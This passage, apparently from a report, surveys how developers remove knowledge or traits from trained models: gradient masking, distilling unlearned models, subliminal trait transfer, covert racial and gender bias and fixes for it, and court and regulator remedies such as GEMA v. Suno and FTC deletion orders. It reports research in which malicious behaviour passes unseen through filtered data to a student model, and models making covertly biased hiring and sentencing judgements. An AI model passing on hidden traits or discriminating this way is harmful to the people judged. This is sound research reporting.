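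Texts on a subject, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, may be anywhere in the training data, so sorting data by owner doesn't help a developer remove that subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by researchers working with Anthropic, describes a method for this case called selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves some of the model's weights for the subject. When a text is labelled as biology, the training program updates only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

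Labels for billions of documents will contain mistakes, and if a filter misses a biology text, the model learns from it as usual. With selective gradient masking, unlabeled biology texts also mostly updated the reserved weights, because those weights already handled biology. On a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology for a given loss of other knowledge than filtering did, whether the filter took out only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Restoring the biology by further training took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU.

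These results are good, but zeroing the reserved weights doesn't guarantee removal as deleting a FlexOlmo expert does, because the other weights may have learned some biology. The developer also has to choose the subject before training. And since the model still trains on the texts, the method doesn't resolve the objection of an author who never agreed to that.

### Distilling an unlearned model

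A developer that made no such preparations can combine approximate unlearning with training a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first investigated why unlearned knowledge comes back so easily. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone as the retrained baseline. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave practically the same answers, even on Korean text. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because much of its Korean had remained in the weights.

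When a new model with random weights was trained to imitate the same English-only model, it relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that developers first apply an ordinary unlearning method and then distil the result into a new student. The student learns to behave like the unlearned model but does not inherit its weights, which could still hold the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In some of their tests, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model retrained on filtered data.

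Training a student from scratch costs about as much as retraining, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, only noise remains and the student starts from scratch. Values in between keep part of the old weights, so the repair is quicker but the unlearned knowledge returns more easily. At the method's strongest settings, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, and producing it took 60 to 80% of the computation that retraining needs. For a run like Grok 4's, using this method instead of retraining would save between $100 million and $200 million. The developer also needs to label only about 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, while filtering means checking all of it.

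Those figures come from models with about 100 million parameters. On Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Lee and colleagues used lighter damage and a very short repair, with 0.015% as much text as the original training. The dangerous knowledge became harder to restore, but the model scored almost five points lower on the general exam MMLU, and some other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suspect that a longer repair would have helped. The result also depends on the quality of the unlearning, because the student model is trained to imitate the unlearned one.

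This is a promising way to remove a dangerous ability from a model, but it would be a poor remedy for a pirated book. The repair uses the original, unlabelled training data, so a developer who doesn't first find and remove the book will use its text again to train the student, with the unlearned model's predictions as the target. Even if the developer does remove it, the student still learns from a model that got part of its ability from the book.

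### What exact removal leaves undone

The image generator CommonCanvas is the closest thing to a public example of perfect removal. Bogen and colleagues suggest treating it as a baseline model retrained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It still draws him, because its licensed pictures include snapshots of him. A photographer who licenses a snapshot from Disney World can't give away Disney's rights in the character.

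The developer could leave out the snapshots and train again, but it is not obvious which other images should go too. Drawings by fans and photographs of children in costumes also show what Mickey looks like, and if the developer removed every cartoon mouse, the model would lose much that nobody objects to. Requests about real people raise the same problem. If a woman asks a developer to remove pictures of her, the developer has to decide whether she means only portraits, or also family photographs and street scenes where she appears in the background.

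A company defending itself in court could use a model like CommonCanvas to argue that an artist's picture didn't cause an output, if the model was trained without the picture and still produces something very similar. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because the remaining data may include copies and imitations of the artist's work, through which the work still influences the model. They are almost as sceptical of the reverse argument, that a clear difference between models trained with and without the picture proves the picture mattered. Two runs on the same data can also answer the same prompt very differently. A fair comparison would need several models of each kind, which is affordable for a small image generator but not at $490 million a run.

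### What later models inherit

Some of the models that have already learned from the old model's answers may belong to competitors. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. If Anthropic had then retrained Claude without some problematic document, MiniMax's models would have kept whatever they had learned from that document through Claude.

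Filtering an old model's answers before training on them does not always protect a developer's own later models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the right format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal. Its answer was the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

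Malicious behavior, a more worrying trait, passed on in the same way. Training another teacher to write insecure code had also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its number lists, but nearly 10% of its student's answers to harmless questions were still malicious, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

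The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass on the love of owls to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A very simple model shows why the shared base matters. Suppose that a model's answer to an input x is the product w · x, where w is its list of weights. The teacher has moved away from the shared base by an amount Δ, which contains the trait. A student that still has the base weights makes an error of Δ · x when it imitates the teacher, and its training step is

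step = learning rate × (Δ · x) × x

The component of this step along Δ is proportional to (Δ · x)², which is never negative. So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher either moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. If the student has a different base, the error also depends on the other differences between the two models, and the step may just as easily point away from the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for a single small training step in neural networks.

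This fits the results of Lee and colleagues, whose students did not acquire the unwanted abilities when they started from random weights. A developer that wants to reuse an old model's answers is therefore safer training a new model from scratch than fine-tuning another copy of the same base. Many companies fine-tune the same base because they build several products on it. Training from scratch prevents only hidden inheritance, however. If the old model's answers openly repeat the accusation against Dorian, a student with any base can learn it. Cloud and colleagues tested preferences and general behaviour, so their experiments do not show whether a specific fact, such as Susan's phone number, could pass through unrelated text in the same way.

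## Prejudice and gaps in the data

Every repair discussed so far starts from a list of material to block, unlearn or leave out. Nobody can write such a list for a prejudice that a model has learned from millions of ordinary documents. There is also nothing to delete when a model works badly for some people because the data contain too little of their speech or writing.

### Why deletion doesn't help

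A model can learn an association that no document states. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a theory from psychology that people pick up stereotypes when groups and traits repeatedly appear together, whatever they consciously believe. Language models also learn from which words appear together. The effect isn't limited to social groups. For example, the verb "cause" is neutral in meaning but has negative associations, because people mostly write about causing damage, illness or chaos. Suppose that a million news reports about crime are all accurate and none is hateful, but reporters mention a suspect's race more often when the suspect is Black. A model trained on them may then link Black people with crime.

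Removing any one of these reports would change almost nothing, because the model would learn the same association from the rest. Deleting openly racist posts is easier and may make slurs less likely, but it leaves the million reports in place. Deleting the reports too would remove much of the model's information about crime and the courts.

African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, illustrates the problem of missing data. Over 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Yet it accounts for only 0.007 to 0.18% of documents in open pre-training datasets, according to figures cited in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026). Unlearning does not address this gap because it aims to produce the model that training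 on less data would have given, and a developer needs more AAE data to make a model handle AAE better.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Suppose an employer uses a model to score 200 job applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group is qualified. The training data contained few résumés from group B, so the model is worse at recognising that group's qualified applicants. With a pass mark of 70, it passes 80 of the 100 qualified applicants from group A and 60 of the 100 from group B, along with 10 unqualified applicants from each group.

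The employer can lower the pass mark for group B without changing the model. In this invented example, each ten-point reduction lets in another ten qualified and ten unqualified applicants.

| Pass mark for group B | Applicants who pass (A / B) | Qualified applicants rejected (A / B) | Unqualified applicants accepted (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, the same as for A | 45% / 35% | 20% / 40% | 10% / 10% |
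| 60 | 45% / 45% | 20% / 30% | 10% / 20% |
| 50 | 45% / 55% | 20% / 20% | 10% / 30% |

A pass mark of 50 gives qualified applicants the same chance in both groups, but the employer then accepts three times as many unqualified applicants from group B as from group A. No pass mark makes all three columns equal. Making them equal would take a model that scored group B as accurately as group A, which would probably require better data about group B. If the groups also differed in the share of applicants who were qualified, even a perfect model would pass a different share of each group.

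Adjusting thresholds works only if the model gives a score and the operator knows each person's group, which is rarely true of a chatbot. Adjusting them by group may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests.

Most audits of language models use another measure, sometimes called counterfactual fairness. The auditor changes only the name on a résumé and checks whether the answer changes. This test doesn't require knowing who is qualified, but a model that rejected every applicant would pass it.

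### What preference training misses

The most common repair is preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that human raters preferred over alternatives. It targets problems that raters can see. A rater can mark down a racist remark, but if the model politely suggests a secretarial job, the rater can't tell that it would have suggested a management job to someone with a different name.

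Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used a method from sociolinguistics to look for covert prejudice in language models, including GPT-4. They gave the models texts in African American English (AAE) or Standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am", and asked what the speakers were like. The prompts didn't mention race, but the models linked AAE with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were more likely to convict AAE speakers and sentence them to death. When asked about African Americans directly, the models were much more positive. Training on human feedback didn't reduce the prejudice against the dialect, and it could widen the gap between the models' open and indirect expressions of prejudice.

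In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 did very well on a standard test of open bias. When a question gave no grounds for choosing between two people, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. Bai and colleagues then asked it to attach "black" or "white" to each word in a series of lists. In one example, it attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones.

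That example may exaggerate racial prejudice, since both colours have other meanings and the model had to choose between them. The decision tests are better evidence. When GPT-4 had to match two candidates with two jobs, it was more likely to recommend the Black candidate as a secretary and the White one as an executive. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased decisions for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the effects were weaker than in the word tests.

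### Newer models

The best evidence of improvement comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Each of 14 models decided whether to call back applicants in 24,024 pairs that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. In a field experiment with human recruiters at large American companies, the gap had been 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured applicants with White-sounding names, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

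Nine of the later models favoured Black-sounding names instead, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues consider this unfair too. They think changes in post-training explain the shift, but they didn't test that, and their sample includes only one model from 2023.

The result also depends on which decision the auditor examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82% on average. In the callback test, by contrast, no model from 2024 or later had significantly favoured men. Some of the salary gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the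 estimate in three of four models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts.

Models stereotype people more when a prompt hints at their group than when it names the group. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaced labels such as "Muslim" with clues such as praying five times a day, asked questions that the text gave no basis for answering, and scored the answers for stereotyping.

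| Models | Group named | Group implied |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with published weights, average | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The three commercial models did much better, although Vedula and colleagues tested them on only 600 examples. The models with published weights did worst on caste, with an average of 0.60. Adding fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt cut their overall average from 0.31 to 0.06, but their caste average was still 0.23. Gender bias nearly disappeared, so a developer that tested only for gender bias would have missed the remaining caste bias.

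Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can also reduce indirect bias. Apsel and Jones ran the word test from Bai and colleagues with and without reasoning, on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181, where 1 again means complete stereotyping. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

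For Claude, Apsel and Jones only switched reasoning on or off, which left the weights unchanged. The associations must therefore still have been in the weights, and reasoning suppressed them. Reasoning did not suppress associations with neutral words like "cause", which suggests that the models had learned to be careful about social groups in particular.

### Editing the model's picture of a group

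A more direct approach is to change how a model represents race or gender while it processes a text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this in several steps. They ran a model on texts about White and Black people, averaged its activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages as the direction for race. They then found the midpoint between the groups along this direction. Whenever the model reads a new résumé, the program applies

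new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If the average position is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the program sets every résumé's position to 2 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The aim is counterfactual fairness, meaning that the decision is the same whichever name is on the résumé.

Karvonen and Marks first showed that telling models not to discriminate was unreliable. It worked in short, artificial tests, but when they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. On the models with published weights, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college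 such as Morehouse, most of whose students are Black. Scores on MMLU, a general exam, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1 to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

The edit does not change the weights, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the original bias. It also suits some tasks better than others, since a hiring tool should ignore a candidate's dialect but a writing assistant should preserve the writer's. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* rated "I'm going to stay in my room" a better continuation than "Imma stay in my room". The researchers corrected this by pushing the activations towards AAE instead of neutralising them. This shifted the models' preferences about twice as far as the best of the alternatives, which included fine-tuning.

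Making a model blind to race can backfire. Vedula and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models that don't detect race in an ambiguous text may produce more stereotypes, because nothing triggers their safeguards.

Tests that look only at a model's answers can also miss differences inside the model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found a direction in the activations of three small models that tracked how expert the user seemed. Adding a phrase such as "I'm a woman" to a question moved the activations along this direction, but the reading level of the answers barely changed with race or gender. The shifts did not always follow stereotypes, and in one model they were toward greater expertise for low-income, Black and Hispanic users. An internal difference is therefore a reason to test further, but does not prove a particular prejudice.

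### Adding what was missing

Further training can target either a model's judgments or its abilities. To change judgments, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rate tweets in African American English (AAE) the same as versions with the same meaning in standard English, on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the model rated each tweet separately, the gap between the two dialects' ratings shrank for about half of the 12 traits. When it rated the two versions side by side, as an employer comparing candidates might have it do, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

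Repairing speech recognition means improving the software's ability to get the words right. Mojarad and Tang describe a 2020 study of five commercial systems, which made roughly twice as many errors for speakers of African American English as for White speakers, even on identical phrases. Developers have since trained larger systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper, on far more audio. But an evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 found that the accuracy gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

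Mojarad and Tang tested five models on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers, looking at two features of African American English. One is dropping a final consonant ("tes'" for "test"), and the other is leaving out "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Leaving out the verb did more to raise the error rate of the whole utterance, while dropping the consonant mainly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to these features did not consistently shrink.

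So adding more speech of every kind has not repaired the gap. Balanced data may not be enough either, since a system that researchers trained on equal amounts of several Irish dialects still recognised some better than others. Mojarad and Tang recommend training on the specific features that cause errors. Developers would also have to check performance on standard English, because adding dialect data to language models has sometimes made them worse at it. Collecting recordings for a purpose can work, and Te Hiku Media's software for te reo Māori is an example, but Te Hiku built its own system instead of repairing someone else's.

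A retrained baseline is no use for judging a repair like this, because it would have the same gap. The developer should instead compare error rates for AAE speakers before and after the new training, on recordings the model has not seen. The speakers also have to agree to supply the data. If a developer scraped their podcasts without asking, the software might understand them better, but the speakers would have the same complaint as the Māori speakers whose language Whisper learned without their community's consent.

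## What courts and regulators require once a model has been trained

Courts and regulators can reject a developer's repair as inadequate and order the developer to stop certain outputs, destroy the source files, pay, retrain the model or delete it. In the main copyright disputes so far, judges and settling parties have relied mostly on the first three remedies. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has gone further by making companies delete models.

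### Stopping certain outputs

Like Company v. Google is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. Like Company owns a Hungarian news site that reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. It sued Google after someone asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a summary of the article. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to, and they haven't set a date for their ruling.

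Like Company relies on press publishers' special right over the online use of their articles, rather than on copyright. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar thinks a chatbot can infringe this right in two ways. It can get round a paywall or another technical barrier to reach an article. Its answer can also follow the article's form of expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original, although repeating the facts is allowed.

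The dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article it was summarising mentioned no such pool, and one that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing answers if such answers are part of its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. A good output filter could therefore protect Google from liability, although KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't say which measures are adequate. Changing Gemini's weights would achieve little, because this part of the case is about articles the chatbot fetches from the web when a user asks a question.

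### Whether the weights are a copy

Blocking outputs may not be enough if a model's weights legally count as a copy of a work, because the developer would still infringe by keeping the model on a server. The Munich Regional Court has twice held that weights can be a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, brought both cases.

In GEMA v. OpenAI, the court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. It found infringement in both the model and its outputs, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. It issued an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages to be decided later. A filter could have kept the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers, but it would not have dealt with the infringement in the model.

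The same judges extended this reasoning to music in GEMA v. Suno on 31 July 2026. Suno sells a program that generates songs from short prompts, and GEMA complained about six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, GEMA gave the program each song's lyrics, title and a musical style, but nothing about the melody. It repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and obtained recognisable versions of the songs. The court reasoned that the same lyrics could be set to entirely different music, so the melodies must have come from the model.

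Suno argued that its weights couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. That is a good argument against the claim that a model contains all its training data, but GEMA's case covered only six popular songs, and models are most likely to memorise material that is repeated in the training data. The court also didn't require an exact copy. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards detail that listeners can't hear.

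Suno also blamed GEMA for provoking the copies. The court disagreed, because repeating a prompt doesn't change the weights or the probabilities. If each of the 2.2 million people who visited Suno in one month of 2024 had entered a prompt that reproduces the song once in 176 attempts, about 12,500 of them would have received it. But few visitors type in the full lyrics of a hit, so the real number was probably far lower.

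The court prohibited four acts. It didn't rule on which repairs would end them, so the answers in this table are inferences from its reasoning.

| Prohibited act | Would a perfect output filter end it? | Would perfect removal from the weights end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the recordings in the United States for training | No, and the past copying would remain unlawful | No, for the same reason |
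| Keeping the songs in weights on German servers | No | Yes |
| Offering the model to the public | Perhaps, because the ruling relied on the songs emerging from simple prompts | Yes |
| Producing the songs as output | Yes | Yes, if it also covers other recordings of the songs |

Suno would still owe damages for past infringement even if removal were perfect. The ruling doesn't make clear whether the injunction covers versions later than v3.5 and v4, so a repaired version could lead to another dispute. Suno can appeal, and an American court might not enforce a German order about copying in the United States.

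A London judge had reached a different result a week before the first Munich ruling. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, the photo agency Getty dropped its claim about training Stable Diffusion because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Wyczik, 2025) reports that the judge found the weights had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

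Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes put Getty's watermark on generated pictures. A filter or a retrained model could prevent that in future.

Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* predicts that an international consensus is years away. But the facts of the cases also differed. GEMA had obtained recognisable songs from the model, whereas the London ruling didn't depend on proof that anyone could recover particular photographs from the weights. A model can memorise one work and not another, so the same weights could be a copy of "Daddy Cool" without being a copy of every song in the training data.

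### The case against the Munich rulings

Wyczik would recognise a copy only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium, because copyright law would otherwise apply to statistical patterns that nobody can read. Wyczik also objects that the court in GEMA v. OpenAI relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus, and wants evidence of how reliably a work can be extracted and whether extraction harms the work's market.

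Wyczik's argument from storage capacity is weaker, because a model too small to store its whole training set could still have room for particular books. Using the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, Wyczik calculates that a model with a billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes, and takes this to suggest that models can't store entire works word for word. But an 80,000-word novel takes up about half a megabyte, so 450 megabytes would be enough for around 900 novels.

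Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* proposes a different division of responsibility. Developers would have to take reasonable precautions, such as removing duplicates from the data, filtering outputs, unlearning and responding to complaints. Users who deliberately extract protected works would be mainly responsible for the result. Suppressing protected text could then be enough, even if some of it remained in the weights. This seems fair when someone sends thousands of altered prompts to extract a book, but less so when a simple prompt produces a famous melody.

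Andres Guadamuz, a law professor at the University of Sussex, also criticizes treating weights as copies. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026), he objects to questions that Szpunar asked at the Like Company hearing. His study of the case with Bonadio, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), sets out the critics' arguments at greater length. Google, the defendant, funded that study. The European Copyright Society, which takes no money from interested parties, also asked the court to be cautious, in a comment by Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026).

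The rulings don't forbid all training. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the first Munich judgment as applying the EU's exception for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) to training that doesn't lead to memorisation. But in the Suno case the court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Under that rule, failed unlearning could affect the legality of the original training as well as the model's future.

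### Why the answer matters for filters

If a model's weights count as a copy of a work, filtering the model's outputs does not end the infringement, however well the filter works. A developer that publishes the weights would also distribute a copy with every download. To comply, a developer would have to remove the work from the weights or stop using the model where the ruling applies. Proving removal would be difficult, because a model may retain a text that it almost never produces.

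If the weights aren't a copy, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers could meet its future duties by blocking infringing outputs. It might still owe money for how it obtained the works.

The Court of Justice may not settle this soon. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises it not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, because training isn't an "online use" of Like Company's articles and nothing shows that Gemini trained on them. Szpunar adds that EU law generally permits training on protected works under the text and data mining exception if developers have lawful access and respect opt-outs, but he warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

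In *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the law professor Philipp Hacker had already predicted that the court could avoid deciding whether a model is a copy. Hacker also warns that if training is lawful under the exception, authors get nothing for it unless they have a contract. He suggests a levy or statutory royalty, which would pay authors without anyone having to change a model.

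### Destroying the files and paying for the books

Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that companies may train on books they have bought, but he did not excuse the pirated copies (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic then agreed to settle Bartz v. Anthropic for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages.

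Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of the 482,460 books covered by the settlement. It must also destroy the original pirated files and copies made from them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). American law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $360 million to $72 billion for this many books. Settling therefore spared Anthropic the risk of a far larger award and the authors the risk of a much smaller one.

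Anthropic didn't have to delete or retrain any model. Co-Lead Class Counsel, who represent the authors, write in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) that the company certified that it had not used copies of the pirated books in any released model. If that is correct, the released models had nothing from those copies to unlearn. Even a perfect repair to a model would not have addressed the wrong, which was downloading and keeping the books.

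The agreement settles only past claims, and none about outputs, so an author who accepts the money can still sue if Claude reproduces their book. Authors whose books lacked a qualifying copyright registration got nothing, although Anthropic may have downloaded those books in the same way. The payment is the same for every covered book, so it doesn't measure what any one book contributed to the company.

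Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the *Bartz v Anthropic* settlement on 20 July 2026 and rejected all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). People had claimed payment for 440,490 of the books. After fees and costs, the settlement would pay about $3,127 for each claimed book, which an author generally splits equally with the publisher if their contract is still in force.

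Appeals may delay the settlement payments. Two groups of lawyers appealed in August over legal fees. A class member then filed a notice of appeal, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027.

Another American case concerns the copying done for training. Ross Intelligence built a legal search tool using material based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying wasn't fair use. Ross had already closed, so repairing its tool would have had no practical benefit.

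Thomson Reuters v. Ross went on appeal to the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The facts also limit what the case can establish about chatbots. Ross's tool found existing court opinions instead of generating text, and it was meant to compete directly with Westlaw. A general chatbot trained on millions of different works may affect the market for any one of them differently.

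### Retraining under data protection law

A demand for retraining is more realistic when the model itself contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It explains how unlawful training affects what anyone may later do with a model.

Suppose a company had no legal basis for training on the page with Susan's phone number. There are three situations:

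- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators must decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company uses such a model, it should first make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. These include looking at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation.
- If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the earlier violation doesn't make the later use unlawful.

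The last situation gives unlearning a clear legal purpose, but the standard for anonymity is demanding. The chance that someone could extract personal data from the model, or get it through ordinary questions, even by accident, must be insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A developer that published its weights would therefore have to assess what people could recover from them, and testing the chatbot with a few plain questions would not be enough.

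The European Data Protection Board wants each model assessed for anonymity, because it didn't accept that models are always anonymous. The legal answer therefore depends on the same measurements of memorisation that researchers use. Hamburg's privacy regulator had argued earlier in 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, and critics of the Munich rulings make a similar argument about songs.

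The opinion also leaves a gap. A company could unlawfully train a model on people's data and make the model anonymous while keeping the general skills the data helped it learn. The company's later use of the model might then be lawful. Regulators could still fine the company for the training, but a small fine wouldn't remove the advantage it gained.

According to the Board, regulators can also temporarily restrict the use of data or order a company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. They may consider whether the company could fix the problem in another way, such as by retraining.

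Soon after the Board published its opinion, Italy's privacy regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The fine was for past conduct, so repairing the model would not have removed the grounds for it. The regulator also required a six-month public information campaign, but it didn't order OpenAI to delete or retrain the model. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In April 2025 Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train its Grok models.

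### Deleting the model

A model deletion order, sometimes called disgorgement, requires a company to destroy a model it trained on wrongly obtained data. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. Its 2021 order against Everalbum applied the remedy to facial recognition.

The FTC made Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, delete the models that it had built with users' photographs. Everalbum also had to delete the photographs from closed accounts and the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without consent. It had turned on facial recognition by default for most users and had kept photographs from closed accounts despite promising to delete them. It had also combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to build facial recognition technology, which it sold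 to other companies.

The order covered any model that Everalbum had developed "in whole or in part" with the users' facial data, regardless of how much those data had contributed or whether the company could make a model unlearn them. Everalbum had to give up the old weights, but it could decide whether to pay for training a new model on photographs that it had permission to use.

The FTC used similar terms in other settlements:

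| Company and year | What the company had done, according to the FTC | What it had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| WW International, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Algorithms derived from the data |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent | Models and algorithms developed with the data |
| Ring, 2023 | Let staff view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
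| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly identified shoppers as suspected thieves | Algorithms and other products developed with the images |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after telling users that its software protected their privacy | Products and algorithms derived from the data |

In most of these cases, retraining on properly obtained data could have produced an acceptable replacement. Rite Aid was different because its use of facial recognition had harmed shoppers, so the FTC also banned it from using the technology for security in its shops for five years. A model trained without the disputed images could still have identified the wrong people.

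The companies accepted these terms in settlements, so no court had to decide after a full trial whether deletion was justified. None of the orders in the table concerned a large general-purpose language model. The orders predate the change in the agency's leadership in January 2025, so they are weak evidence of what it would demand now.

Some researchers use "disgorgement" more narrowly, to mean removing the effects of improperly used data from a model. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), by Achille, Kearns and colleagues, who had ties to Amazon, describes ways to do this without retraining the whole model. If a regulator accepted such methods, the company could keep the repaired model instead of starting again. But an order that covers anything developed "in part" from the data would still require the company to delete the repaired model, unless the regulator changed the order's wording.

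### When is deletion excessive?

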